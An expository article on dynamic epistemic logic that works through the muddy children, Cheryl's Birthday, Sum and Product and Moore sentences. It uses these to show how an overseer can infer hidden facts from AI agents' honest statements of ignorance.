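# What an AI agent's statements of uncertainty reveal to an overseer

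## How can a statement about ignorance carry information about the world?

Epistemic logic studies what it takes for someone to know a fact and what people can know about each other's knowledge. Dynamic epistemic logic, which grew out of it in the late 1980s, studies how that knowledge changes when somebody speaks. Puzzles drove much of the work in both fields, and in many of those puzzles people learn something because somebody admits to not knowing. "I don't know" is true in some circumstances and false in others, so a listener who trusts it can rule out the circumstances in which the speaker would have known. An overseer, meaning a person or system that hears what AI agents say and must work out facts it cannot observe, can reason the same way.

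Suppose a company has two access keys, one for payroll and one for its mail server, and an alarm has shown that at least one of them leaked. The overseer and an AI agent both know about the alarm. The agent has also read the payroll key's log, which shows whether that key leaked, but it has no information about the mail key beyond the alarm. The overseer, who has read no logs, asks the agent whether the mail key leaked, and the agent answers, "I can't tell."

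The overseer can now conclude that the payroll key leaked, even though it never asked about that key and the agent never mentioned it. If the log had shown that the payroll key was safe, the agent would have deduced that the other key had leaked, and it would have had an answer. This inference requires the overseer to know which log the agent read and to assume that the agent is honest and capable of a one-step deduction.

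### Worlds, knowledge and common knowledge

Logicians formalize this kind of reasoning with epistemic models. A possible world is one complete way the facts could be, given what the parties have heard so far. After the alarm there are three: only the payroll key leaked, only the mail key leaked, or both did. An epistemic model consists of a set of possible worlds and, for each agent, a specification of which worlds that agent cannot tell apart. The agent in the example cannot tell "only payroll" from "both", because the payroll log is the same in either case, but it can tell both of these from "only mail".

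In *To Be Announced*, van Ditmarsch (2020) writes such a model as a triple (S, R, V). S is the set of worlds, R gives each agent a relation linking the worlds that agent cannot distinguish, and V records which basic facts hold in each world. For knowledge, the relation is normally an equivalence relation, meaning that every world is linked to itself, links run in both directions, and worlds connected by two successive links are also linked directly. Each agent's relation therefore sorts the worlds into separate groups, and the agent can tell which group it is in but cannot distinguish between the worlds in that group.

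Agent a knows p at a world w, written K_a p, if p is true in every world that a cannot tell apart from w. Since w is always one of those worlds, whatever an agent knows is true. Halpern and Moses call this the knowledge axiom in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), and note that philosophers usually use it to separate knowledge from belief.

Agent a does not know *whether* p when it does not know that p and does not know that not-p, written ¬K_a p ∧ ¬K_a ¬p. In the model, this holds at a world when the agent's group there contains at least one world where p is true and at least one where it is false. An ignorance statement ("I don't know whether p") is therefore a claim about the speaker's group of worlds. The speaker's group can differ from world to world, so the claim can be true in one world and false in another. The statement carries information about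 the facts only through this variation, which was enough in the case of the two keys.

The definition also applies to knowledge about knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* uses an example in which Ann and Bob each hold a card, red or white, and see only their own, which gives four possible worlds. Ann cannot tell apart worlds that differ only in Bob's card, and Bob cannot tell apart worlds that differ only in Ann's. These relations alone imply that Ann does not know the colour of Bob's card, that Ann knows that Bob knows it, that Bob knows that Ann knows this, and so on.

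Halpern and Moses write E p for "everyone in the group knows p", E² p for "everyone knows that everyone knows p", and so on. A fact is common knowledge when E^k p holds for every k, which is much stronger than everyone knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once one student says it out loud, none of them can still think that.

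Common knowledge can be pictured as a walk between possible worlds. The walk starts at the actual world, and each step leads to a world that some agent cannot tell apart from the current one. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every world the walk can reach. One step reaches the worlds that each agent considers possible, and two steps reach the worlds that each agent thinks another agent might consider possible. A world that no agent considers possible can still be two or three steps away.

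### What a public announcement does

A public announcement is a truthful statement that everyone hears, and everyone knows that everyone hears it. It changes an epistemic model by removing every world in which the statement is false. The facts in the remaining worlds and the links between those worlds stay the same. What everyone knows is then re-evaluated in the smaller model.

Announcing φ in the model M deletes every world where φ is false, leaving a smaller model M|φ. To check whether ψ holds at a world after the announcement, we evaluate φ there in M and then ψ in M|φ. The order matters when φ is about knowledge, because deleting worlds can change the knowledge that φ describes. The announcement changes nothing physical. Agents come to know more only because their groups contain fewer worlds.

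Van Ditmarsch points out that when an agent a in the model states p, logicians treat the statement as "a knows p", since a can vouch for no more than that. This makes no difference when p is a statement of a's own ignorance. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent that does not know something also knows that it does not know it, so p and "a knows p" delete the same worlds.

In the example of the two keys, the agent's "I can't tell" is false in only one of the three possible worlds, the one where only the mail key leaked. The overseer can therefore rule that world out, and the payroll key has leaked in both of the others. Neither the overseer nor the agent can tell whether the mail key leaked too.

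The deletion rule goes back to a 1989 conference paper by the logician Jan Plaza. Plaza, in *Dynamic epistemic logics*, describes earlier logics of knowledge as static, with no way to express how communication changes what agents know. The 1989 paper, reprinted as *Logics of public communications* (2007), gave a general method for puzzles such as muddy children (below) and Sum and Product, a harder one about two hidden numbers. In 1997 Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld independently published a similar logic that also allowed for untruthful announcements and for announcements that only part of the group hears. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) expanded a 1998 conference paper that added common knowledge and covered cases where one agent only suspects that others have talked, and their approach became dominant.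 In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the deletion rule in a checker for conversations with language models (AI systems that produce text). The checker treats a reported observation as a public announcement, and they calibrated its handling of worlds on the muddy children puzzle.

### Three muddy children and a listener who sees nothing

Alice, Bob and Carol have been playing outside, and Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads but Carol does not. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not his or her own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then asks whether any of them knows whether he or she is muddy, and all three answer at the same time. He asks again, and they answer again. The children are assumed to be truthful, because lies would spoil the deductions, and to reason perfectly. All of this is common knowledge among them. Van Ditmarsch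 (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, finds a possible ancestor in an 1823 footnote to Rabelais about a parlour game with charred cork and smeared faces.

Now add an overseer on the telephone, who hears every word and sees no foreheads at all.

Each of the three children has either a muddy or a clean forehead, so there are eight possible worlds. For each world, the table shows which children are muddy and, in each round, which children could tell whether their own forehead is muddy.

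| Who is muddy | Who can tell in round one | Who can tell in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (the father's statement deletes this world) | |
| Only Alice | Alice | (deleted) |
| Only Bob | Bob | (deleted) |
| Only Carol | Carol | (deleted) |
| Alice and Bob | nobody | Alice and Bob |
| Alice and Carol | nobody | Alice and Carol |
| Bob and Carol | nobody | Bob and Carol |
| All three | nobody | nobody |

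The father's statement rules out the world in which nobody is muddy, so seven remain. In the world where only Alice is muddy, she sees two clean foreheads. Before her father spoke, she could not tell that world from the one in which nobody is muddy, but now she would know that she is muddy. The same goes for Bob in the world where only he is muddy, and for Carol in the world where only she is.

All three children answer, "I don't know." This can't be true of all three if only one child is muddy, so their answers rule out the three worlds with a single muddy child. Four of the seven worlds remain, the three with two muddy children and the one with three.

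After this deletion, Alice knows that she is muddy. She sees mud on Bob and none on Carol, so her two possibilities were "Alice and Bob" and "only Bob", and the second has been deleted. Bob knows that he is muddy by the same reasoning. Carol sees mud on both of them, so she still can't rule out either "Alice and Bob" or "all three". In the second round, Alice and Bob therefore say that they know, and Carol says that she doesn't. Of the four remaining worlds, only the actual one, "Alice and Bob", fits those answers, so Carol now knows that she is clean.

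An overseer who can't see any of the foreheads rules out the same worlds as the children do, and its count of possible worlds falls from eight to seven, then four, then one. Each statement rules out the worlds in which it would be false, and those depend on what the speakers can see, regardless of what the listener can see. The overseer therefore needs to know who can see whom, but doesn't need to see anyone itself.

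Private information does help Alice find the answer sooner. She never has more than two possible worlds to choose between, and she knows which is real after the first round of answers, when the overseer still has four possibilities left. The overseer catches up because Alice and Bob reveal in the next round that they know. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), a textbook by Ronald Fagin and colleagues, describes common knowledge as what "any fool" knows. An overseer with no private information usefully fits that description, since at each stage of this puzzle it knows exactly what is common knowledge among the children. In other settings it can know less. If two agents watch the same coin land in front of them, the result is common knowledge between them, but someone listening by phone doesn't know it.

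How much the overseer learns depends on exactly what it hears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solutions to Cheryl's Birthday, Muddy Children, and Sum and Least Common Multiple* works through a version in which the second round yields only the statement that some child knows. That statement rules out the world where all three children are muddy and leaves three others, so a listener learns that two children are muddy but not which two. Baltag and colleagues let only the two muddy children speak. The first round then leaves five worlds instead of four, because the world where only the third child is muddy remains possible. The second round still narrows the five to one. A statement can also be made without speech. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) treats the children's failure to step forward when their father asks them to as an announcement that none of them knows.

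The overseer would have learned more from a second round in which every child answered "I don't know" than from the first. The bottom row of the table is the only one in which nobody can tell in round two, so those three answers would have proved that all three children were muddy, even though no child had claimed to know anything.

The pattern holds for any number of children. Each round in which every child says "I don't know" rules out the remaining worlds with the fewest muddy children. Van Ditmarsch shows by induction that if m children are muddy, they realise it in round m, and the clean children realise they are clean one round later. The induction step repeats Alice's reasoning. A muddy child who sees m − 1 muddy foreheads expects those children to speak up in round m − 1 if they are the only muddy ones. When they don't, the child knows that she or he is muddy too.

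In larger groups, information can arrive very unevenly. With ten children, there are 1,024 possible worlds. Suppose five are muddy. After the father's statement and four rounds in which every child says they don't know, the overseer has learned only that at least five are muddy, which leaves 638 worlds. In the fifth round five children say they know, which leaves one world. Their answers can identify that world only because the earlier rounds ruled out every world with fewer than five muddy children.

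### Why the father has to speak

When two children are muddy, every child can already see at least one muddy child. The father tells them something each of them knows, but without his announcement they could not begin to work out whether they are muddy themselves.

Before he speaks, the model contains all eight worlds. Each world has a partner that differs only in whether Alice's forehead is muddy, and Alice cannot tell the two apart. The same is true for Bob and Carol. So "I don't know whether I'm muddy" is true for every child in all eight worlds, and announcing it rules out none of them, however often the children repeat it. The overseer learns nothing from these statements either. If it had found out separately that there was some mud, it could rule out the no-mud world, but the children's answers would not let it rule out any others.

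In Halpern and Moses's analysis, the father changes the children's level of knowledge. Before he speaks, everyone knows that at least one child is muddy (m), so E m holds, but E² m does not, because not everyone knows that everyone knows m. Alice sees mud only on Bob, so she considers it possible that Bob is the only muddy child. In that world, Bob would see two clean foreheads and might think that nobody is muddy. Every child can rule out the no-mud world, but it is still two steps from the actual one, through Alice's uncertainty and then Bob's. As long as it stays in the model, Alice learns nothing from Bob's "I don't know", because he would say it even if he alone were muddy. The father's statement removes that world, so Alice can then learn from Bob's answer whether he is the only muddy child.

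In general, with k muddy children, E^(k−1) m holds beforehand, and the muddy children need E^k m to work out their state. A public statement supplies every level at once, but private statements do not. Halpern and Moses remark that if the father had taken each child aside and said the same thing without the others noticing, it would not have helped at all. Van Ditmarsch describes a version in which the news comes in envelopes, and the children know that each of them will get it at some point but not when. Two of the three children are muddy, and all three have received their envelopes before the first question. Still, nobody ever steps forward, because each muddy child has to allow for the chance that the other is silent only because the news has not reached them yet.

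The same condition applied to the two access keys. If the agent had never heard about the alarm, it could not have inferred anything about the mail key from a clean payroll log. It would have said "I can't tell" whatever the log showed, and the overseer, who did know about the alarm, would have been wrong to conclude that the payroll key leaked. A statement of ignorance is informative only if the speaker would have known the answer in some world the listener has not yet ruled out. To judge that, an overseer has to know both what the agent had heard and what it could observe. When several agents are listening to each other, the overseer also has to know what each agent could assume the others had heard.

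## How do "I don't know" and "you couldn't know" reveal two hidden numbers?

The muddy children speak only about their own ignorance. An agent can also make a second-order statement, which is a statement about what somebody else knows or could know, such as "you couldn't know". This can rule out many more worlds than a plain "I don't know", as two puzzles show. Cheryl's Birthday has ten possible worlds and can be solved by hand in a few minutes, while Sum and Product has 2,352.

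### Cheryl's Birthday

Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard a list of ten dates, one of which is her birthday. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day, and both know she has done this.

| | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | | × | × | | | × |
| June | | | | × | × | |
| July | × | | × | | | |
| August | × | × | | × | | |

Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday but knows that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard answers that he didn't know at first but now does. Albert says that now he knows too.

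Joseph Yeo set this problem for a 2015 schools contest in Singapore. According to Van Ditmarsch, Hartley and colleagues (2017), who include Yeo, it became famous after a television presenter disagreed with his wife about the answer and posted it on Facebook, and newspapers in several countries picked it up.

Albert knows which row of the table the birthday is in, and Bernard knows which column. We learn nothing from Albert's statement that he doesn't know the birthday himself, because every month's row contains at least two dates.

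His remark about Bernard, however, narrows the dates. Bernard would know the birthday at once if the day were 18 or 19, since each appears only once in the table. Albert can be sure Bernard doesn't know only if his own month contains neither day. This eliminates May, which contains the 19th, and June, which contains the 18th, and leaves five dates.

Bernard has heard this too. Two of the five dates fall on the 14th, and if the birthday were either of them, he still couldn't tell which. He says he knows, so three dates remain: July 16, August 15 and August 17. If the month were August, Albert would have two dates left. Albert says he knows, so the birthday is July 16.

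In symbols, Albert's claim about Bernard is K_A ¬⋁_d K_B p_d. Here p_d means "the birthday is d", and K_B p_d means that Bernard knows the birthday is d. The symbol ⋁_d means "for at least one of the ten dates d", so ⋁_d K_B p_d means that Bernard knows the birthday, whichever date it is. Since ¬ means "not" and K_A means "Albert knows that", the whole formula means that Albert knows Bernard doesn't know the birthday.

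The K_A at the front is why the statement rules out whole months. Albert can't tell the dates in May apart, so a claim about what he knows is true on all of them or on none. A month is therefore ruled out if even one of its dates would have let Bernard know the answer. May 19 is such a date, so May 15 is ruled out too, even though Bernard would not have known the answer on May 15.

If Bernard had opened the conversation with "I don't know," he would have ruled out only May 19 and June 18, leaving eight dates. Albert's statement rules out five dates because it also tells us that Albert knew Bernard didn't know.

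Confusing the two statements leads to a popular wrong answer, August 17. That answer would be correct in a different conversation, where Bernard opens with "I don't know", Albert replies "I don't know either", and Bernard then says that he knows. After Bernard's first statement, June 17 is the only June date left, so Albert's reply rules it out. Of the seven dates that remain, only August 17 has a day that appears once. Yeo suspects that the puzzle spread so widely because people argued over July 16 and August 17.

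### Freudenthal's puzzle

The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published the Sum and Product puzzle in 1969. Someone chooses two different whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose sum is at most 100. He tells one person, called Sum, only their sum, and another, called Product, only their product. All of this is common knowledge between them. Product says, "I don't know the numbers." Sum replies, "I knew you didn't." Product says, "Now I know them," and Sum says, "Now I know them too." The puzzle is to work out the two numbers from this conversation.

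Martin Gardner, who wrote a column on mathematical games, called the problem "impossible" because it seems to give too little information. Van Ditmarsch considers it one of the best puzzles of its kind because solving it depends on second-order uncertainty.

In *Sum and Product in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van Ditmarsch, Ruan and Verbrugge trace the puzzle's possible ancestors to British puzzle books of the 1940s. In one, a Mr. Ptolemy tells an inspector that three other people live in his house, that their ages multiply to 1,296 and that their ages add up to the house number. The inspector can see the house number, but he says he can't be sure of the ages. The reader can then work out that the house number is 91, because it is the only total that fits more than one set of ages (1, 18 and 72, or 2, 8 and 81).

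Freudenthal's puzzle uses the same idea at two levels. Some pairs of numbers would have given Product the answer immediately. If the numbers were 2 and 3, he would have been told 6, which can only be 2 × 3. If they were 2 and 4, he would have been told 8, and the only permitted pair with that product is 2 and 4. Product didn't know the numbers, so both pairs are impossible. We can call a pair a giveaway if no other permitted pair has the same product.

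The pair (14, 16) isn't a giveaway. Its product, 224, is also 7 × 32, 8 × 28 and 4 × 56, so Product would truthfully say that he doesn't know. But Sum would have been told 30, which is also 7 + 23, and 7 × 23 = 161 is a giveaway because both factors are prime. Sum could not have ruled out that Product already knew, so he could not have said "I knew you didn't", and (14, 16) is impossible as well.

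Sum's reply has the same form as Albert's. If K_P(x, y) means that Product knows the pair, the reply is K_S ¬K_P(x, y), and it rules out whole sums just as Albert's ruled out whole months. It also makes Product's opening remark redundant for a listener, because if Sum knew that Product didn't know, then Product didn't know. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore leave the opening remark out of their calculation and evaluate "I knew" as of the moment before anyone has spoken.

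### The ten sums that survive

There are 2,352 permitted pairs, with sums from 5 to 100. A sum remains possible after Sum's reply only if none of the pairs that add up to it is a giveaway. Four observations are enough to find the sums that remain.

We can rule out every even sum. Every even number from 8 to 100 is the sum of two different primes, which always form a giveaway. The remaining even sum, 6, can only be 2 + 4, which is also a giveaway.

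An odd sum is also ruled out if it is 2 more than an odd prime. For example, 13 is 2 + 11, and 2 × 11 is the only permitted way to factor 22. This leaves 24 odd sums.

Every sum from 55 upwards is ruled out because one of its pairs contains 53. For example, 57 is 53 + 4, and any other way of splitting 53 × 4 into two factors would include a multiple of 53 that is at least 106, which is over the limit. This leaves eleven sums.

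Finally, we can rule out 51 because it is 17 + 34. Their product is 578, and the only other pair of whole numbers above 1 with that product is 2 and 289.

The ten sums left are 11, 17, 23, 27, 29, 35, 37, 41, 47 and 53. To check that they survive, we need to show that the product of every pair with one of these sums can be split in another permitted way. Each pair has one even number and one odd number, so we can usually halve the even number and double the odd one. For example, (4, 7) becomes (2, 14), which has the same product. The largest sum this produces is 100, when (4, 49) becomes (2, 98).

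The trick fails when the even number is 2, but then the odd number is never prime, so we can move one of its factors to the 2, as from (2, 15) to (6, 5). The trick also fails for (9, 18), which turns into itself, and for (7, 28), which becomes (14, 14), but those products can also be split as 6 × 27 and 4 × 49.

These ten sums cover 145 pairs. Product, who has followed the same reasoning, now says he knows the numbers. He can know them only if no other pair among the 145 has the same product. The table shows how many pairs meet this condition.

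| Sum | Pairs after "I knew you didn't" | Pairs after "Now I know them" |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 3 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 23 | 10 | 3 |
| 27 | 12 | 9 |
| 29 | 13 | 9 |
| 35 | 16 | 10 |
| 37 | 17 | 7 |
| 41 | 19 | 13 |
| 47 | 22 | 13 |
| 53 | 25 | 18 |
| Total | 145 | 86 |

Sum's last remark shows that his sum is 17, because he can know the numbers only if his sum has a single pair left, and 17 is the only such sum. To find that pair, we can check each of the seven pairs that add up to 17 for other possible pairs with the same product.

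| Pair | Product | Rival among the 145 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 15) | 30 | (5, 6), sum 11 |
| (3, 14) | 42 | (2, 21), sum 23 |
| (4, 13) | 52 | none |
| (5, 12) | 60 | (3, 20), sum 23 |
| (6, 11) | 66 | (2, 33), sum 35 |
| (7, 10) | 70 | (2, 35), sum 37 |
| (8, 9) | 72 | (3, 24), sum 27 |

The only other permitted split of 52 is 2 × 26, which has the sum 28. Sum's reply ruled out 28, so the numbers are 4 and 13.

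### How much each statement tells an outsider

Nobody told us either the sum or the product. An overseer who reads the transcript and knows the rules can find the pair the same way, although neither speaker mentions a number.

We can measure the information in a statement by counting the worlds it removes. If all the worlds are equally likely, a statement that reduces N worlds to n supplies log₂(N/n) bits. Albert's first remark supplied one bit because it halved the possible dates from ten to five.

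| Statement | Pairs left | Bits for the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2,352 | |
| Sum: "I knew you didn't" | 145 | 4.0 |
| Product: "Now I know them" | 86 | 0.8 |
| Sum: "Now I know them too" | 1 | 6.4 |

Together, the three statements supply 11.2 bits, enough to pick out one pair from 2,352. This figure assumes that every pair is equally likely. If the person choosing the numbers prefers small ones, the number of bits changes, but the statements still rule out the same pairs.

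The speakers and the outsider learn different amounts from the same remarks. Product, who was told 52, starts with only two possibilities, (4, 13) and (2, 26), so "I knew you didn't" gives him one bit, which is enough to identify the pair. Sum starts with seven possibilities, and Product's "Now I know them" reduces those to one, which gives Sum 2.8 bits but the outsider less than one. The closing remark tells Product nothing, since he already knows the pair and can work out that Sum knows it too, but it is the most informative line in the conversation for the outsider. An overseer therefore shouldn't skip a remark merely because it told the agents nothing new.

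A listener can even learn something from speakers who never find out the answer themselves. In *A Blind Guess*, a puzzle by Jonathan Welton that van Ditmarsch, Hartley and colleagues analyse, three players each have a digit on their forehead. They know that the three digits can be arranged into a three-digit square number. Two players can see everyone's digit but their own, and the third is blind. All three are supposed to call out when they know their own digit.

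For a long time nobody speaks. Each further stretch of silence rules out arrangements in which one of the sighted players would have known the answer by then. This leaves six arrangements, and in those neither sighted player can ever work it out. The blind player has a 4 in all six, and so announces a 4.

### The same conversation with a different answer

The solution (4, 13) depends on the limit of 100 being common knowledge between the speakers. Jan Plaza considered a version in which the speakers know of no upper limit. In that version, four pairs of numbers below 100 fit the conversation: (4, 13), (4, 61), (16, 73) and (64, 73).

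The pair (4, 61) shows what changes without the limit of 100. Its sum is 65, which is also the sum of 12 and 53. If Product knew about the limit and had 636, the product of 12 and 53, he could work out both numbers. Sum would have to allow for that, so he couldn't say "I knew you didn't." Without the limit, Product would also have to consider 6 and 106, so he couldn't identify the pair from 636. Nor could he identify any other pair with the sum 65 from its product, so Sum can truthfully make his remark.

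Suppose an overseer knows that the numbers are below 100 and that their sum is at most 100, and wrongly thinks the speakers know this too. It reads the transcript and concludes that the numbers are 4 and 13, when they could just as well be 4 and 61 or 16 and 73. The overseer couldn't detect the error from the transcript, because the speakers say the same words in every case.

Plaza's paper suggested that the same four pairs would remain even if the speakers knew of an upper limit of 100. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that only (4, 13) would. With (64, 73), for example, the speaker who knows the product could identify both numbers immediately, because 73 is prime and any other split would need a number of at least 146, which is above the limit.

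A known limit can also be too low. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues found that the limit on the sum must be at least 65 for (4, 13) to be the answer, even though 4 and 13 add up to only 17. With a limit of 64, no pair fits the conversation.

The cause is the pair (6, 31), which has little to do with the solution. Its product, 186, is also 3 × 62, and those two numbers sum to 65. A limit of 64 excludes that alternative, so (6, 31) becomes a giveaway and Sum's first reply rules out the sum 37. But (2, 35), which also sums to 37, was the only rival to (7, 10) in the table above. Without it, Product would know the numbers if they were 7 and 10, just as he would if they were 4 and 13. Sum, holding 17, could not tell which pair it was and could never say "Now I know them too."

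The puzzle also stops having a unique answer if the limit is raised far enough. Once the speakers know only that the sum is at most 1,685, their conversation fits (4, 61) as well as (4, 13).

John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote about a version with different rules but the same answer, 4 and 13. The two numbers may be equal, each can be as high as 99, and Sum adds "I don't know either" to his first reply. That addition is redundant, because each of the ten remaining sums can be split in several ways.

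Giovanni Panti proved that if the speakers know of no upper limit and the sum is at least 7, their only common knowledge at the start is that the sum is at least 7, along with whatever follows from that. Sum may be considering only seven pairs and Product only two, but by moving repeatedly between pairs with the same sum or the same product, we can reach every pair whose sum is at least 7. Even so, three truthful remarks about knowledge are enough for both speakers to identify the numbers.

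### Checking the answer by machine

Computers can do these eliminations. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues used DEMO, Jan van Eijck's model checker, a program that determines in which worlds of a model a formula is true. Their code lists the 2,352 pairs, links pairs with the same sum for one agent and pairs with the same product for the other, and then applies the three announcements in order. It contains no number theory about primes or giveaways. After two announcements, 86 pairs remained, and after the third, only (4, 13) did.

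The result can be written as a single formula:

[K_S ¬K_P(x, y)] [K_P(x, y)] [K_S(x, y)] (x = 4 ∧ y = 13)

The expression [φ]ψ means "if φ is true, then ψ holds after someone announces it". The whole formula means that if all three remarks are true when the speakers make them, the numbers are 4 and 13. It holds in all 2,352 worlds. In each world other than (4, 13), at least one remark would be false, so the formula is true by default.

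That default causes trouble in a search for the answer. In *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022) solved Cheryl's Birthday by translating the conversation into an ordinary logical formula, without knowledge operators, and passing it to general-purpose solvers. With the "if" version, the solvers could have returned dates on which Albert or Bernard would have said something false. The researchers used a version that also requires each announcement to be true. The translation took 0.10 seconds, and the faster of the two solvers then took 0.60 seconds to find July 16.

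DEMO needed much more computation for Sum and Product. The full puzzle took 34,962 seconds, or nearly ten hours, on a PC with a 1.8 GHz processor. The program allocated about 9 gigabytes of memory over the run, but it reused much of this and never needed it all at once. Lowering the limit on the sum to 65 cut the run to 27 minutes. The model for the full puzzle had only 3.7 times as many worlds and links in total as the model for 65, but it took 22 times as long to check.

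Much of the running time came from the way the program evaluated formulas, and rewording the formulas made it much faster. One way to check that Product doesn't know the pair is to test, in every world and for every possible pair, whether he knows that it is the right one. Testing only the pair that is actually right in that world is quicker, and it is enough because nobody can know something false. With a limit of 60, this change cut the time for Sum's first reply from almost six hours to twelve minutes. A later version of DEMO solved the whole puzzle in under a second.

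The puzzle has since become a standard test for such programs. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023) uses it to compare two compact ways of storing epistemic models.

Lifschitz (2023), in *On Program Completion, with an Application to the Sum and Product Puzzle*, formalized the puzzle without possible worlds, building on a formulation by Jayadev Misra. Lifschitz calls a number "puzzling" if it is the product of more than one pair still under consideration, and "possibly easy" if it is the sum of some pair whose product isn't puzzling. Sum's first reply leaves only the pairs whose sum is not possibly easy. Product's "Now I know them" then leaves only those whose product is no longer puzzling, and Sum's last remark leaves only those whose sum belongs to a single remaining pair. Given these definitions, CLINGO, a standard logic-programming tool, returned 4 and 13.

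An overseer could hand this part of the work to a program, but would first have to list the starting worlds and specify which of them each agent can tell apart. DEMO can run with a limit of 64 or 100, but it can't determine which limit the speakers had in mind. It can't run Plaza's version, which has no limit and therefore infinitely many pairs.

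## Does an agent that says "I don't know" and then "I know" contradict itself?

In the first round, Alice said she didn't know whether her forehead was muddy, and in the second she said she did. Both answers were true when she gave them, though an overseer who compared them might suspect a lie. She had seen nothing new between the rounds, but Bob's "I don't know" had ruled out one of her two possible worlds.

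A statement of ignorance describes the speaker's information at one moment, and the conversation keeps changing that information. Some remarks even make themselves false by changing it.

### Remarks that make themselves false

*Characterizing Successful Formulas* (Saraf and Sourabh, 2012) gives an example in which a butterfly has landed on Bob's head, where Ann can see it and Bob can't. Ann tells him, "There is a butterfly on your head and you don't know it." This is true when she says it, because Bob can't yet tell whether there is a butterfly. Her remark rules out the possibility that there isn't one. Bob now knows about the butterfly, so the second half of her sentence has become false and she can't truthfully repeat it.

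Logicians call this an unsuccessful update, meaning a true announcement that becomes false because somebody made it. The term applies even though Ann succeeded in telling Bob about the butterfly. Her sentence has the form p ∧ ¬K_b p, "p is true and Bob doesn't know it". Such sentences are called Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it sounds absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p".

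Ann can know that her sentence is true, but Bob never can, because he would have to know p and also know that he doesn't know p. Whatever an agent knows is true, so he would both know p and not know it. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) shows that when there is only one agent, the statements it can never know are exactly those the agent always learns something from when they are true and someone announces them. They are also exactly the statements that always become false after being announced enough times.

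Sum's "I knew you didn't know" is also an unsuccessful update, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out. Product used that statement to identify the numbers as 4 and 13, so "Sum knows that Product doesn't know" was true just before Sum spoke and false just after.

Sum's remark would have become false even if Product had learned too little from it to find the answer. Suppose the numbers were 2 and 15. After the remark, Product still can't choose between (2, 15) and (5, 6). But Sum, who was told 17, can't rule out (4, 13), and Product would now know the answer if that were the pair. So Sum no longer knows that Product doesn't know. Each of the ten surviving sums includes at least one pair that Product could now identify, so the remark has become false in all 145 remaining worlds.

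### Which statements stay true

An agent that knows a plain fact still knows it after worlds are deleted, because the fact holds in every world in the agent's group, including those that remain. An agent is ignorant of whether p is true only while its group contains both a world where p is true and one where p is false, so a later remark can end that ignorance by deleting all the worlds of either kind.

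In *The Secret of My Success* (2006), Hans van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi proved that a statement always stays true after it is truthfully announced if it is built only from basic facts and their negations, using "and", "or" and "agent a knows that". Product's "Now I know them" is of this kind. They also proved that a statement always stays true after a truthful announcement if and only if the announcement always makes it common knowledge. After Ann speaks, the butterfly is common knowledge between her and Bob, but her sentence can't be, because it is no longer true.

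"I don't know" falls outside this class, but saying it can't make it false either. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove this for Product's opening remark. If Product doesn't know the numbers, his group contains at least two pairs. He wouldn't know the numbers whichever of those pairs was the real one, so his remark is true of every pair in the group and deletes none of them.

A speaker therefore can't learn a fact just by admitting that it doesn't know it. Several speakers can learn from each other's admissions, which is why "none of us knows" became false as soon as the muddy children had said it. When an agent moves from "I don't know" to "I know", an overseer should look for something another agent said in the meantime, or for evidence that reached the agent privately. A real agent may also have needed more time to think, a possibility left out here because in this logic every agent reasons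 perfectly and instantly.

Nobody has a simple test that tells, for every statement, whether announcing it can make it false. Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, solved this problem for a single agent and found that Moore sentences are responsible for every such case. With several agents, there are other causes. Saraf and Sourabh show that "I know that you consider p possible" can become false by being announced, although it asserts no basic fact that the listener lacks. Sum's remark works in much the same way. Saraf and Sourabh left the general case open, and *True Lies* (2016) reports that researchers had long sought, without success, a general description of the multi-agent statements that always become false when announced.

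### Consecutive numbers

A puzzle about two neighbouring numbers shows both speakers passing from ignorance to knowledge. Anne and Bill hear that someone has chosen two consecutive natural numbers, with 0 allowed. Each of them then hears one of the numbers in a whisper. They have this conversation:

- Anne says, "I don't know your number."
- Bill says, "I don't know your number."
- Anne says, "I know your number."
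- Bill says, "I know your number."

We can write each possible world as a pair, with Anne's number first. At the start, Anne could know Bill's number only if hers were 0, because 0 has just one neighbour. Her first remark therefore rules out only (0, 1).

If Bill's number were 0, he would know that Anne's was 1. If his were 1, hers would have to be 0 or 2, and because she has just ruled out 0, he would now know that it was 2. So when Bill says he doesn't know, he rules out (1, 0) and (2, 1).

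Anne now says she knows. If her number is 1, Bill's must be 2, because he has ruled out 0. If hers is 2, his must be 3, because he has ruled out 1. With any larger number, she would still have two possibilities. This leaves (1, 2) and (2, 3), and Bill can tell which is right by looking at his own number.

| Statement | Equivalent fact | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anne: "I don't know" | Anne's number isn't 0 | (0, 1) |
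| Bill: "I don't know" | Bill's number isn't 0 or 1 | (1, 0) and (2, 1) |
| Anne: "I know" | Anne's number is 1 or 2 | all except (1, 2) and (2, 3) |
| Bill: "I know" | already certain | none |

An overseer learns that one of the numbers is 2, but not which pair is right. Anne and Bill have known from the start which of them holds the even number, but nothing they say reveals this to the overseer.

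If Anne's number is 2, she can work out the answer partly because she first said "I don't know." Had she said nothing, Bill would have said "I don't know" even with a 1, so his reply wouldn't have helped her rule out 1.

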